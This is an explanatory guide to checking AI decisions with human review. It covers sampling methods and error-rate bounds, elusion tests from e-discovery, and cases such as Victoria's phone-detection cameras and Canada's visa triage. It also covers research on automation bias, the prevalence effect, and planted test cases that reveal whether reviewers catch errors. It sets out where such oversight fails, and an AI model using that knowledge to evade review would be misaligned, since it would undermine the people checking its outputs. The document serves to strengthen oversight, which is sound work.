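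A matched action may also fail to achieve its purpose. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over 60 days on simulated household and work matters, such as an insurance policy put at risk by a payment dispute. The best system took a suitable action, and had it accepted, for 68.6 per cent of the problems, but resolved the problem or protected the user's position in only 61.6 per cent. A program that compared the agent's commands with the replies would have counted the difference, 7 per cent of the problems, as successes.

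## Choosing which cases people review, and how many

Since matching does not detect wrong outputs, people have to check the outputs against the evidence. Few organisations can do that for every case, so they must decide how many cases to review and which ones. Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. A review can still miss a serious problem if it covers too few cases or leaves out the ones that contain the errors.

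### What a clean sample can show

A benefits office draws 300 of last month's claims at random, and its reviewers find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If one claim in every 100 were wrong, the chance that 300 random claims would all be right is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. With a higher error rate, a sample with no errors would be even less likely. The office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of last month's claims are wrong. This figure is the *upper bound*, the highest error rate still compatible with the sample.

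For a clean sample of *n* cases, the upper bound *p* is the rate at which the chance of finding nothing falls to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if all are right | Chance of including an error if 0.1% of cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 95% |

The total number of cases does not appear in the formula. A sample of 300 with no errors gives the same bound whether the office decided 10,000 claims or 10 million. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. If the office decided 600 claims and reviewed 300 of them without finding an error, the bound would be 4 wrong claims in 600, or 0.67 per cent.

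Small reviews often miss rare errors. In an office that decides a million claims a year, an error rate of 0.1 per cent affects 1,000 people, but a review of 300 randomly chosen claims will probably include none of those errors. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n* if a review of *n* claims finds no errors, and rises to about 4.7/*n* if it finds one.

### Does sampling fail as volume grows?

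Matthew Arthurs, who has managed insurance technology programmes, argues in *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that human review weakens as AI increases the number of decisions. He imagines an insurer whose decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a week while the share that people review falls from 10 per cent to 5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a week | 1,000 | 5,000 |
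| Decisions reviewed | 100 | 250 |
| Upper bound if all are right | 3% | 1.2% |
| Wrong decisions a week at that bound | 30 | 60 |

The argument against sampling is wrong about how much the insurer knows about its error rate. The insurer knows more after the change, because 250 reviews are more informative than 100. Even if the review team could still manage only 100, the insurer would know as much as before.

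Arthurs is right that more people could be harmed. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, reviewers correct about one of the ten errors each week before the change and leave nine. Afterwards they correct two or three of the 50 and leave 47 or 48. An organisation that reviews one case in every *k* and finds no errors may still have about 3*k* errors among all its cases. To keep that figure at 30 a week, the insurer would have to review about 500 of the 5,000 decisions, which is 10 per cent again. The share of cases reviewed therefore determines how many errors could remain in total, while the number of reviews determines how well the organisation knows its error rate.

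Arthurs objects to organisations treating sampling as a complete system of control, not to sampling itself. He recommends reviewing more cases after the model or data changes, or when complaints rise.

### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a *simple random sample*, every case has the same chance of selection. A program can give each claim a random number and select the 300 claims with the lowest numbers. If the office saves the starting value of the random number generator, an auditor can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped an awkward claim for an easy one. Taking the first 300 claims on a Monday could bias the sample, because claims submitted over the weekend may differ from the rest.

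A simple random sample can include too few cases from a small group. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 come from self-employed people whose incomes are harder to read. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 of them, and even if all 50 were right, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be about 6 per cent. In a *stratified sample*, the office divides the claims into groups, or strata, and draws randomly from each. If it reviewed 500 self-employed claims and 500 others and found no errors, the upper bound would be 0.6 per cent for each group.

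The office must then correct for having reviewed so many self-employed claims. It does this by giving each reviewed case a weight of one divided by its chance of selection:

| Group | Claims | Reviewed | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Others | 95,000 | 500 | 190 | 1 | 190 |

The reviewers found 21 errors in 1,000 claims. Weighted, these correspond to 390 errors in 100,000 claims, or 0.39 per cent. The unweighted rate of 2.1 per cent would overstate the problem by a factor of more than five.

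A *risk-weighted sample* gives each case its own chance of selection, which might depend on the size of the payment or on a risk score. Each reviewed case is then weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so very small chances make the estimated number of errors unstable. If a claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance is selected and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors. Setting a minimum chance of, say, 1 in 100 means no claim can count as more than 100.

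### Reviewing only suspicious cases

Many organisations review only the cases where the AI was least confident or that led to a complaint. This finds more errors per hour of work than random selection if low confidence or complaints are a reasonable guide to errors. However, it cannot give the error rate across all cases, because the other cases had no chance of being selected and weighting the reviewed ones cannot correct for that.

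Suppose an office reviews the 500 outputs, out of 10,000, in which the AI was least confident, and finds 50 errors. The error rate among those 500 is 10 per cent, but the other 9,500 could contain no errors or several hundred. If the software uses last year's rate table, the AI may read every payslip with high confidence and every payment will still be wrong. Complaints also miss errors, because people who are overpaid have little reason to complain.

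An organisation can combine both kinds of review. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole, checks a tool that transcribes officers' meetings and extracts the important information. Recidiviz first limits the tool to 20 meetings a week, then 50, and staff review every output. At the next stage, with up to 200 meetings a week, they review 10 per cent of outputs, including every one that an AI judge flags. After full release, they still read all the flagged outputs and a sample of those the judge rated as good. If the tool makes too many errors at any stage, Recidiviz moves it back to the previous one.

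The sample of outputs that the AI judge didn't flag is important because it can reveal errors the judge doesn't recognise. The 10 per cent stage provides much less evidence of these errors. It covers only 20 outputs a week, so if the judge flagged 15, staff who kept to the limit could review only five of the others. Even if they found no errors in those five each week for ten weeks, the error rate among unflagged outputs could still be 6 per cent.

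### How much a review would help

The cases most likely to be wrong may not be the best ones to review, even when the aim is to correct errors rather than measure them. A reviewer can quickly correct a wrong number if the right one is in a table beside it. An answer that exaggerates a study's findings may be harder to correct, because the evidence may not show what the answer should have been.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations in one score:

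*review value = r × c × h / q*

Here *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is how serious the error would be, and *q* is the cost of the review. The researchers set *c* at 1.00 and *h* at 1 for a wrong number, and *c* at 0.09 and *h* at 2 for an exaggerated scope. If every review costs the same, a claim with a 90 per cent risk of exaggerated scope scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2, or about 0.16. A number with a 50 per cent risk of being wrong scores 0.50, so the reviewer should check the number first.

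The researchers tested the score on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong. When there was capacity to review 144 answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost nothing but wrong answers. However, a reviewer could use the evidence to correct about 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by review value.

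Although the review-value ranking corrected more errors than the risk ranking, it left more harm unreviewed when Park and colleagues weighted each error by its seriousness. In one detailed run, it selected none of the exaggerated answers. The gain in corrected errors also depends on values that the researchers chose. When they changed these values at random by up to 0.3, the review-value ranking still corrected more errors in 84.3 per cent of trials. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers counted an error as corrected if fixed rules allowed it.

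The experiment is a good reason to consider what a reviewer could do about an error before putting it at the top of the queue. An organisation that ranks cases this way still needs a separate random sample, because reviewers would otherwise never see a kind of error that always ranks low.

### Passed-over cases

Reviewers should also check a separate random sample of the cases not selected for review. These cases are usually the largest group, so even a low error rate can mean many errors.

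In Victoria, the AI rejected the images of about 26.8 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025. Suppose the department had drawn 3,000 of these vehicles at random and found no offence. The upper bound on the share of rejected vehicles with a missed offence would be 0.1 per cent. There could still be as many as about 26,800 missed offences, or one for every seven infringements the police issued.

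The department might instead want to be confident that the AI missed no more than one offence for every 100 infringements issued. That would be about 1,885 missed offences among 26.8 million vehicles, a rate of 0.007 per cent. To establish this, reviewers would need to examine about 42,700 vehicles and find no offences. At ten seconds each, this would take one person about 119 hours. Jenoptik's staff reviewed images of about 4.6 million flagged vehicles in the same period, so the sample would increase that number by less than 1 per cent.

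The sample described earlier, one in every 1,000 rejected vehicles, would add evidence each month. If it contained no missed offences after 27 months, the shortcut for clean samples would limit the total number missed to about 3,000.

With so many images, reviewers would probably find at least one missed offence. If the AI missed an offence in one of every 2,000 vehicles it rejected, a sample of 42,700 would contain about 21, from which the department could estimate a total of about 13,400. The department could also look for a common cause of the misses, such as glare or a badly angled camera, which would help it improve the system.

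The department could stratify the sample by camera and time of day, so that it includes enough images taken at night or at rarely used sites. It could also review extra images that the AI almost flagged, since many of the misses may be among them. It should count these separately, because when the AI fails to detect a phone at all, it may score the image too low to be in this group. The department could use its existing image checks, which the Victorian Auditor-General's Office describes, for this purpose if it draws enough images at random.

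### The elusion test

US lawyers have a standard method for sampling passed-over cases. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of emails and other documents and hand over the relevant ones. Keyword searches or machine-learning software pick out likely documents, and people may never read the rest, which lawyers call the *null set*. In an *elusion test*, reviewers read a random sample of the null set to estimate what share of it is relevant.

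The parties disputed this test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), a case about a prescription medicine. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that documents were missing. This put the burden of identifying missing documents on people who had not seen them, much as relying on complaints does with offences that a camera missed. The plaintiffs instead wanted a random sample of the null set. The judge ordered the sample, and eDiscovery Daily's *Court Sides with Plaintiff's Proposal, Orders Random Sample of the Null Set* reports that the defendants also had to hand over any relevant documents found in it. The defendants objected to the expense, but the National Law Review reports that the judge found their argument far from adequate.

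The null set can include documents that people rejected. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck fan, in which an agreed order required the plaintiff to repeat part of its search and run an elusion test. Its null set covered documents the search terms had missed and documents reviewers had judged irrelevant. A camera program that followed this design would sample the images its staff rejected as well as those the AI rejected.

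Mondaq's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* cites a court order for a sample with 95 per cent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The usual formula gives 2,401 documents:

*n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² = 2,401*

This is the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. If only 1 per cent are relevant, the same sample gives a margin of about 0.4 points. Even so, 1 per cent of a million-document null set is 10,000 missed documents, so the parties should base the sample size on how many misses they can accept.

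*There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes elusion testing as increasingly popular, partly because the results are easy to interpret. But those results can also be misleading. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 relevant ones, and a search returns 5,000 of these and nothing else. Of the 995,000 documents left in the null set, 5,000 are relevant, so elusion is only 0.5 per cent even though the search missed half of the relevant documents.

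*Recall* is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, which is 50 per cent in this example. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look too high. It recommends also sampling the documents people have already labelled relevant or irrelevant, since some labels may be wrong. For the Victorian cameras, if the 188,493 infringements were everything the AI found, 26,800 missed offences would mean that it missed about one in eight of all offences, which is easier to judge than an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

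### Canada's checks on automated visa approvals

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has used software since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications, at first only those submitted online from China and India. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, interviewed government employees about how it works. Rules written by officers pick out the complicated applications, and rules produced by machine learning sort the rest into three tiers. The software approves the eligibility of applicants in the simplest tier. An officer still checks these applicants for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision, but normally does not review their eligibility.

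These automatic approvals resemble passed-over cases, because the software's finding ends one part of the review. To check them, the department sent a random 10 per cent to officers each day for a full assessment, without telling the officers which applications the software had approved. The department required the officers' decisions to match the software's 99 per cent of the time. Nalbandian reports that the software had met this standard up to February 2020.

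The design is good because the sample comes from cases that would otherwise escape review, and the officers cannot be influenced by an approval they don't know about. The fixed share is less helpful, because officers would review only five applications on a day with 50 approvals but 500 on a day with 5,000. The 99 per cent standard also allows a fair number of errors. With 1,000 approvals a day, one disagreement among the 100 reviewed would suggest about ten doubtful approvals that day.

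The check does not cover applications that the software did not approve, but officers examine those in full. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) confirms that the software cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. If the software wrongly treats a simple application as complicated, the applicant will probably wait longer and an officer will have more work.

The department extended the system to applications from all other countries in January 2022. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says that "a certain percentage" of the automatic approvals still go to full human review, but doesn't give the figure. Publishing how many files were reviewed and how many disagreements there were would make the check more useful to outsiders. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which analysed the system's official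 impact assessment and discussions among applicants on Reddit, found that applicants often relied on one another's knowledge to interpret decisions.

Other Canadian systems use similar checks. For some work permits, a tool that uses fixed rules, not AI, approves eligibility automatically. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* says that after reviewers from another department asked for a clearer plan, IRCC specified that staff would fully assess a random sample twice a week. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes random manual checks of benefit claims for which a system predicts no change in payment.

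### When errors come in groups

One faulty update or badly placed camera can affect many cases at once, so errors often occur in groups. This matters when an office selects whole batches for review. Suppose it takes 15 batches of 20 claims, each from a single day. If one claim in a batch is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong for the same reason, so the 300 claims provide less evidence than 300 drawn separately. The formula for how many separate claims they are worth is:

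*effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of claims reviewed, *m* is the number in each batch, and *r* is the correlation within a batch. The correlation is 0 if claims in the same batch are no more alike than any others, and 1 if every batch is either entirely correct or entirely wrong. With 20 claims in a batch and a correlation of 0.1, the sample of 300 gives as much information as 300 / 2.9, or about 103, independent claims. If all 300 are correct, the upper bound is about 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. With a correlation of 1, the sample would give as much information as 15 independent claims.

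Drawing claims individually from the whole month's list avoids the problem, and software makes this easy. But even a well-drawn sample is evidence only about the period it covers. If the office installs a faulty update on 1 June, 300 error-free claims from May will not reveal the fault.

When reviewers find an error, they should also look at nearby cases that may share its cause. They should leave those extra cases out of the error rate, because the office chose them for being near a known error.

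### A sampling plan for a housing allowance

Imagine an office that decides 30,000 housing allowance claims a quarter. Its AI reads the documents, and its software pays most claims automatically. The software closes a claim without payment if the AI finds that the claimant is not entitled to anything, and sends uncertain claims to an officer.

Before drawing any cases, the office writes down its sampling method, the number of reviews and the error rate it will tolerate. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists these among the details that organisations should document. The office then divides the claims into four groups.

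| Group | Claims | Reviewed | Weight | Errors a clean sample still allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid automatically, employed claimant | 18,000 | 900 | 20 | About 60 |
| Paid automatically, self-employed claimant | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | About 15 |
| Closed without payment by the software | 4,000 | 800 | 5 | About 15 |
| Decided by an officer | 6,000 | 300 | 20 | About 60 |

The office reviews a larger share of claims from self-employed people because their incomes are harder to read. It also reviews a larger share of closed claims because the claimants receive nothing and no officer has looked at their documents. At ten minutes a claim, the 2,400 reviews take 400 hours a quarter, a little less than one full-time job.

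If all four samples are clean, the upper bound for the whole office is about 60 errors, or 0.2 per cent of claims. The last column adds up to 150, but it is very unlikely that all four groups would contain as many errors as the column lists and that none would appear in the samples.

A program outside the AI supplier's control draws the claims individually at random each night, before the system deletes any documents. Reviewers also examine 40 suspicious claims a week, starting with those where a correction would help most. The office counts these in its error rate only if the random draw also selects them.

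Suppose that in the first quarter the random sample contains one error among the employed claimants, 12 among the self-employed, two among the closed claims and none among the officers' decisions. That is 15 errors in 2,400 reviews, or 0.63 per cent. With the weights, the estimate is 90 errors (20 + 60 + 10) in 30,000 claims, or 0.3 per cent. Two thirds of the estimated errors are in the self-employed group, which makes up a fifteenth of the claims, so the office should investigate that group first.

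When the office changes the model, the parser or the rate table, it starts a new count. It also reviews an extra 300 randomly chosen claims decided in the first week after the change. If the new version gets at least 1 per cent of claims wrong, this sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including an error.

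## Organising human review so that errors are found

The sampling plan for the housing allowance assumes that a reviewer who opens a faulty claim will notice the fault. In experiments, doctors, recruiters and volunteers often failed to notice faults of this kind. An organisation can remove some of the causes by reorganising the work.

### Deference to the machine's answer

People who check a machine's answer often accept it even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard categories. Each X-ray came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the wrong category for 12 of the 40 X-rays in the main test. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category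 about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

Doctors also miss errors in written drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. The study was small and no real patient was at risk, so the figures may not hold in a clinic.

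Some people ignore good advice from an AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group worked alone, another saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the second AI could lead them to discriminate.

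Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, although most would have earned more by following either. The researchers concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The biased AI still influenced them. Participants who worked alone tended to favour women, while those who saw the biased grades tended to favour men. This second group rejected much of the AI's advice without removing its bias, so frequent disagreement with a machine does not prove that people are finding its mistakes.

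### Rare errors are easy to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by asking volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures made of overlapping photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

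Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The additions were too few to make cancer noticeably more common in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

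A particular kind of error can be rare even if errors as a whole are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of banned item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

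In the housing allowance example, reviewers found 15 errors in 2,400 claims, or one in every 160. Most were probably misread incomes, and a payment to the wrong person might turn up once a year. The office can't apply these miss rates to its own reviewers, because reading documents differs from searching pictures. But it has good reason to expect them to miss some errors, especially the rarest kinds.

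### Too little time or too little evidence

Reviewers make more mistakes when they have to hurry. In a small pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), five radiologists read abdominal scans at their usual speed and at twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10 to 26.6 per cent.

The US health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of very fast review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software picked out claims for tests or procedures that the company would not pay for given the diagnosis, and that its doctors then rejected these claims in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software only matched codes and did not use AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place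 after treatment.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures on rejected claims were not evidence that a doctor had considered each case. A patient whose claim is rejected may have to pay the bill. Whether the software counts as AI does not affect the value of the review.

More time won't help a reviewer who lacks the evidence, such as the payslip on page 23 that the AI never read. Without that evidence, omissions are the hardest errors to spot. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes, explains that reviewers must recognise what is absent to find an omission, whereas other errors are visible on the page.

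### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An office can reduce reviewers' deference to the AI by hiding its answer until they have recorded their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

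The method may therefore lead a doctor who is using AI to treat a patient to reject good advice. This matters less when an office is checking the AI, because the office wants an independent answer to compare with the AI's and can send every disagreement to a third person. Canada's immigration department similarly hid from officers which visa applications the software had approved.

### Using two reviewers

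A second reviewer should find some of the errors that the first one misses. If each misses 30 per cent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9 per cent of errors will be missed by both. But if the same errors are hard for everyone to spot, the second reviewer may find almost none of those the first one missed.

The evidence on adding a second reader is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research by Wolfe and others in which a target missed by one searcher was usually missed by the other too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions one study in which adding a second reader reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

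The office also has to decide what to do when reviewers disagree. If it investigates a claim whenever either reviewer objects, it will find more errors but also pursue more false alarms than if it investigates only when both object. The reviewers should work separately, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may defer to it, as people defer to a machine.

### Planting errors

An office can also insert cases with known errors into the normal queue. These planted errors show how many errors reviewers find, and may help them find more. Becker and colleagues describe a system used in airport security that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

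Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. In their simplest experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, one in ten of which contained a T. Adding 50 pictures with a planted T, followed by feedback, raised the share of real Ts that students found. In another experiment, with two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

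When the researchers planted only one of the two targets, students became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the picture. A benefits office that planted only misread incomes might therefore make its reviewers better at finding those but no better at noticing payments to the wrong person. The office should plant every kind of error it wants reviewers to find.

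Adding planted targets did not clearly work better than using a second reader. Chen and Howe compared the two methods in laboratory tests in which each person viewed the same number of pictures. In the first method, two people examined each picture and a third settled disputes, as at the breast screening service in Victoria. In the second, one person examined each picture, and enough planted targets were added to raise the share of pictures with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. Participants using the second method seemed to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms. The researchers found no convincing improvement in the ability to distinguish pictures with a target from those without, and did not recommend a clinical trial. In the first of two experiments, participants using the second method also took longer to decide that a picture contained no target, averaging 22.8 seconds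 compared with 13.5, so planted cases can slow down other work.

The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted errors because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Each planted claim needs a hidden label that stops the software from paying it or entering it in the register.

### Limits on time, rotation and authority

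Forcing reviewers to slow down does not seem to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried several ways to reduce missed rare targets, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Detection improved only with short periods in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback, but false alarms also increased. Limiting how many cases a person handles in a day is more promising, because it removes the reason to hurry.

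The evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks is only indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare ones to wandering attention. A change of task might restore attention, but an office should check this by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers find early and late in a session.

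*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. The first two depend largely on the employer. For example, a benefits officer needs the claimant's original documents and must be able to change a decision without asking a manager whose targets depend on approving claims quickly.

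Formal permission to override the AI may not be enough. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out to be right. An office can provide both by writing down the grounds for overturning a decision and telling reviewers what happened in the cases they questioned.

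### What the arrangements cost

The benefits office spends 400 hours a quarter on 2,400 reviews of ten minutes each. The table adds the time each arrangement takes, using assumed figures that an office should replace with its own.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Extra hours a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers before seeing the AI's answer | One minute a claim to compare the two | 40 |
| Second independent reviewer | Ten minutes a claim, and ten more for a third person on one claim in ten | 440 |
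| Planted cases | 100 cases at ten minutes each | 17, plus the time to prepare them |
| Rotation and a daily limit | A ten-minute handover after every four hours | 17 |
| Original documents | Two minutes a claim to open and search them | 80 |
| Authority to overturn | 15 minutes to explain each of 50 overturned decisions | 13 |

Having a second reviewer check every claim takes more than twice as much time as all the other arrangements combined, and the evidence that it finds more errors is mixed. The office could adopt the other arrangements first and have a second reviewer check a random tenth of the claims, which would take about 44 hours. If the second reviewer often found errors that the first had missed, the office would have a reason to extend second review to more claims.

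### How Victoria reviews its camera images

Victoria's camera program combines several of these arrangements. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office describes the following stages for images that the AI flags.

| Stage | Who does it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| First check | One Jenoptik employee | Whether the image may show an offence |
| Session check | Jenoptik team leader | Whether the camera session was valid, for example in the right location |
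| Double check | Two Jenoptik employees, working independently | Whether they agree on an outcome |
| Dispute | Jenoptik team leader | The outcome when the two disagree |
| Final decision | Victoria Police | Whether the driver committed an offence |

If the two employees are both unsure, or the team leader can't settle a dispute, Jenoptik sends the image to the police. Police staff can ask a supervisor about difficult images. Jenoptik and the police also meet to discuss trends in the doubtful images, and Jenoptik uses the police decisions to improve its procedures.

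The design gives drivers good protection against wrongful fines. Suppose each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking an innocent driver's image for an offence. If the mistakes were unrelated, all four reviewers (the first employee, the two employees at the double check and the police officer) would make the same one in about 6 images per million. The real risk is probably higher, because a wallet that looks like a phone to one person may look like a phone to everyone. The session check addresses a different risk, that a camera in the wrong place could invalidate every image from that session, however clearly each one showed an offence.

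The police also have a reason to be careful, because a driver can contest a fine in court and the police bear the cost and risk of the case. But the images they receive may bias them towards finding offences. They fine about six of every seven drivers whose images reach them, and Chen and Howe note that when targets are common, people become more likely to report one even where there is none. The department could test for this bias by planting some images of innocent drivers among those it sends to the police.

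The proportions are reversed at the first check, where only about one in 20 flagged vehicles goes on to the police and a single employee can end a case by rejecting the image. The prevalence effect suggests that employees will miss some real offences, which would let some offenders go without harming innocent drivers.

None of these people normally sees the images that the AI rejects, so adding more reviewers would not reveal the offences it missed. The department could mix the random sample of rejected images described earlier into the first employee's queue. Employees could then no longer assume that the AI had flagged every image they saw, which would make their judgements more independent.

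### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often answer criticism of an algorithm by promising that a person will oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring such oversight. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms well, although the evidence suggests that people can't. The reviewer makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt it without the justification it might otherwise have had to give. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

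Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then examine and approve the agency's justification.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports part of his argument. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from it that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Participants knew that the biased AI used gender and nationality, yet their choices still shifted towards its output.

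Green's critics can reply that such results come from review without enough support, and that well-organised review does find errors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In Victoria, reviewers and police stop about 96 per cent of flagged cases from becoming fines. If the state instead fined everyone the AI flagged, it would send out more than 20 times as many fines, many of them to innocent drivers.

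People can also do things that a more accurate algorithm would not. *Better together*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing bias. A benefits officer can accept a late document from a claimant who was in hospital, and can be asked to explain the decision.

This reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, but it does not answer Green's main demand. A law that required only "human review" would treat Victoria's reviewers, who reject many bad flags, the same as Cigna's doctors, who could not have read what they signed. An agency that presents human review as a safeguard should have to show how many errors its reviewers find.

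### Telling a working review from a formality

The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a low rate may mean either that the AI is usually right or that reviewers aren't reading its outputs. Reviewers with a high rate may be alert, or they may be rejecting good decisions along with bad ones, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

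Edits to AI drafts are just as ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues had editing figures for 960 of the AI-drafted notes in their study, and doctors signed 143 of them unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent across doctors. Some of the unedited notes may have been correct, and a doctor who rewrites most of a note for style can still leave a wrong dose in it. The spread is a reason to look more closely at the doctors who edit least and most.

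The time spent on each case can show that a reviewer is not checking the outputs. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, so a doctor who signs every note within five seconds is probably not checking them. The office should look at the time for each case as well as the average, because a reviewer who approves 90 claims in a second each and spends ten minutes on each of the other ten still averages about a minute per claim. A long time is only weak evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have left the case open while away from the desk.

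Planted cases give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers find errors. Half should contain errors and half should be correct, so that a reviewer cannot do well by rejecting everything. The table shows four imagined offices that each planted 50 of each kind.

| Office | Real claims overturned | Typical time | Planted errors found | Correct planted claims overturned | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
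| A | 0.2% | 8 seconds | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Staff approve claims without reading them |
| B | 0.2% | 10 minutes | 12 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Staff read the claims but defer to the AI or lack the evidence |
| C | 0.6% | 10 minutes | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | The review finds most errors |
| D | 12% | 10 minutes | 41 of 50 | 6 of 50 | Staff find errors but also overturn good decisions |

Offices A and B have the same override rate but need different remedies. Office A has to give its staff time to read, whereas office B could check that the original documents are available and hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided.

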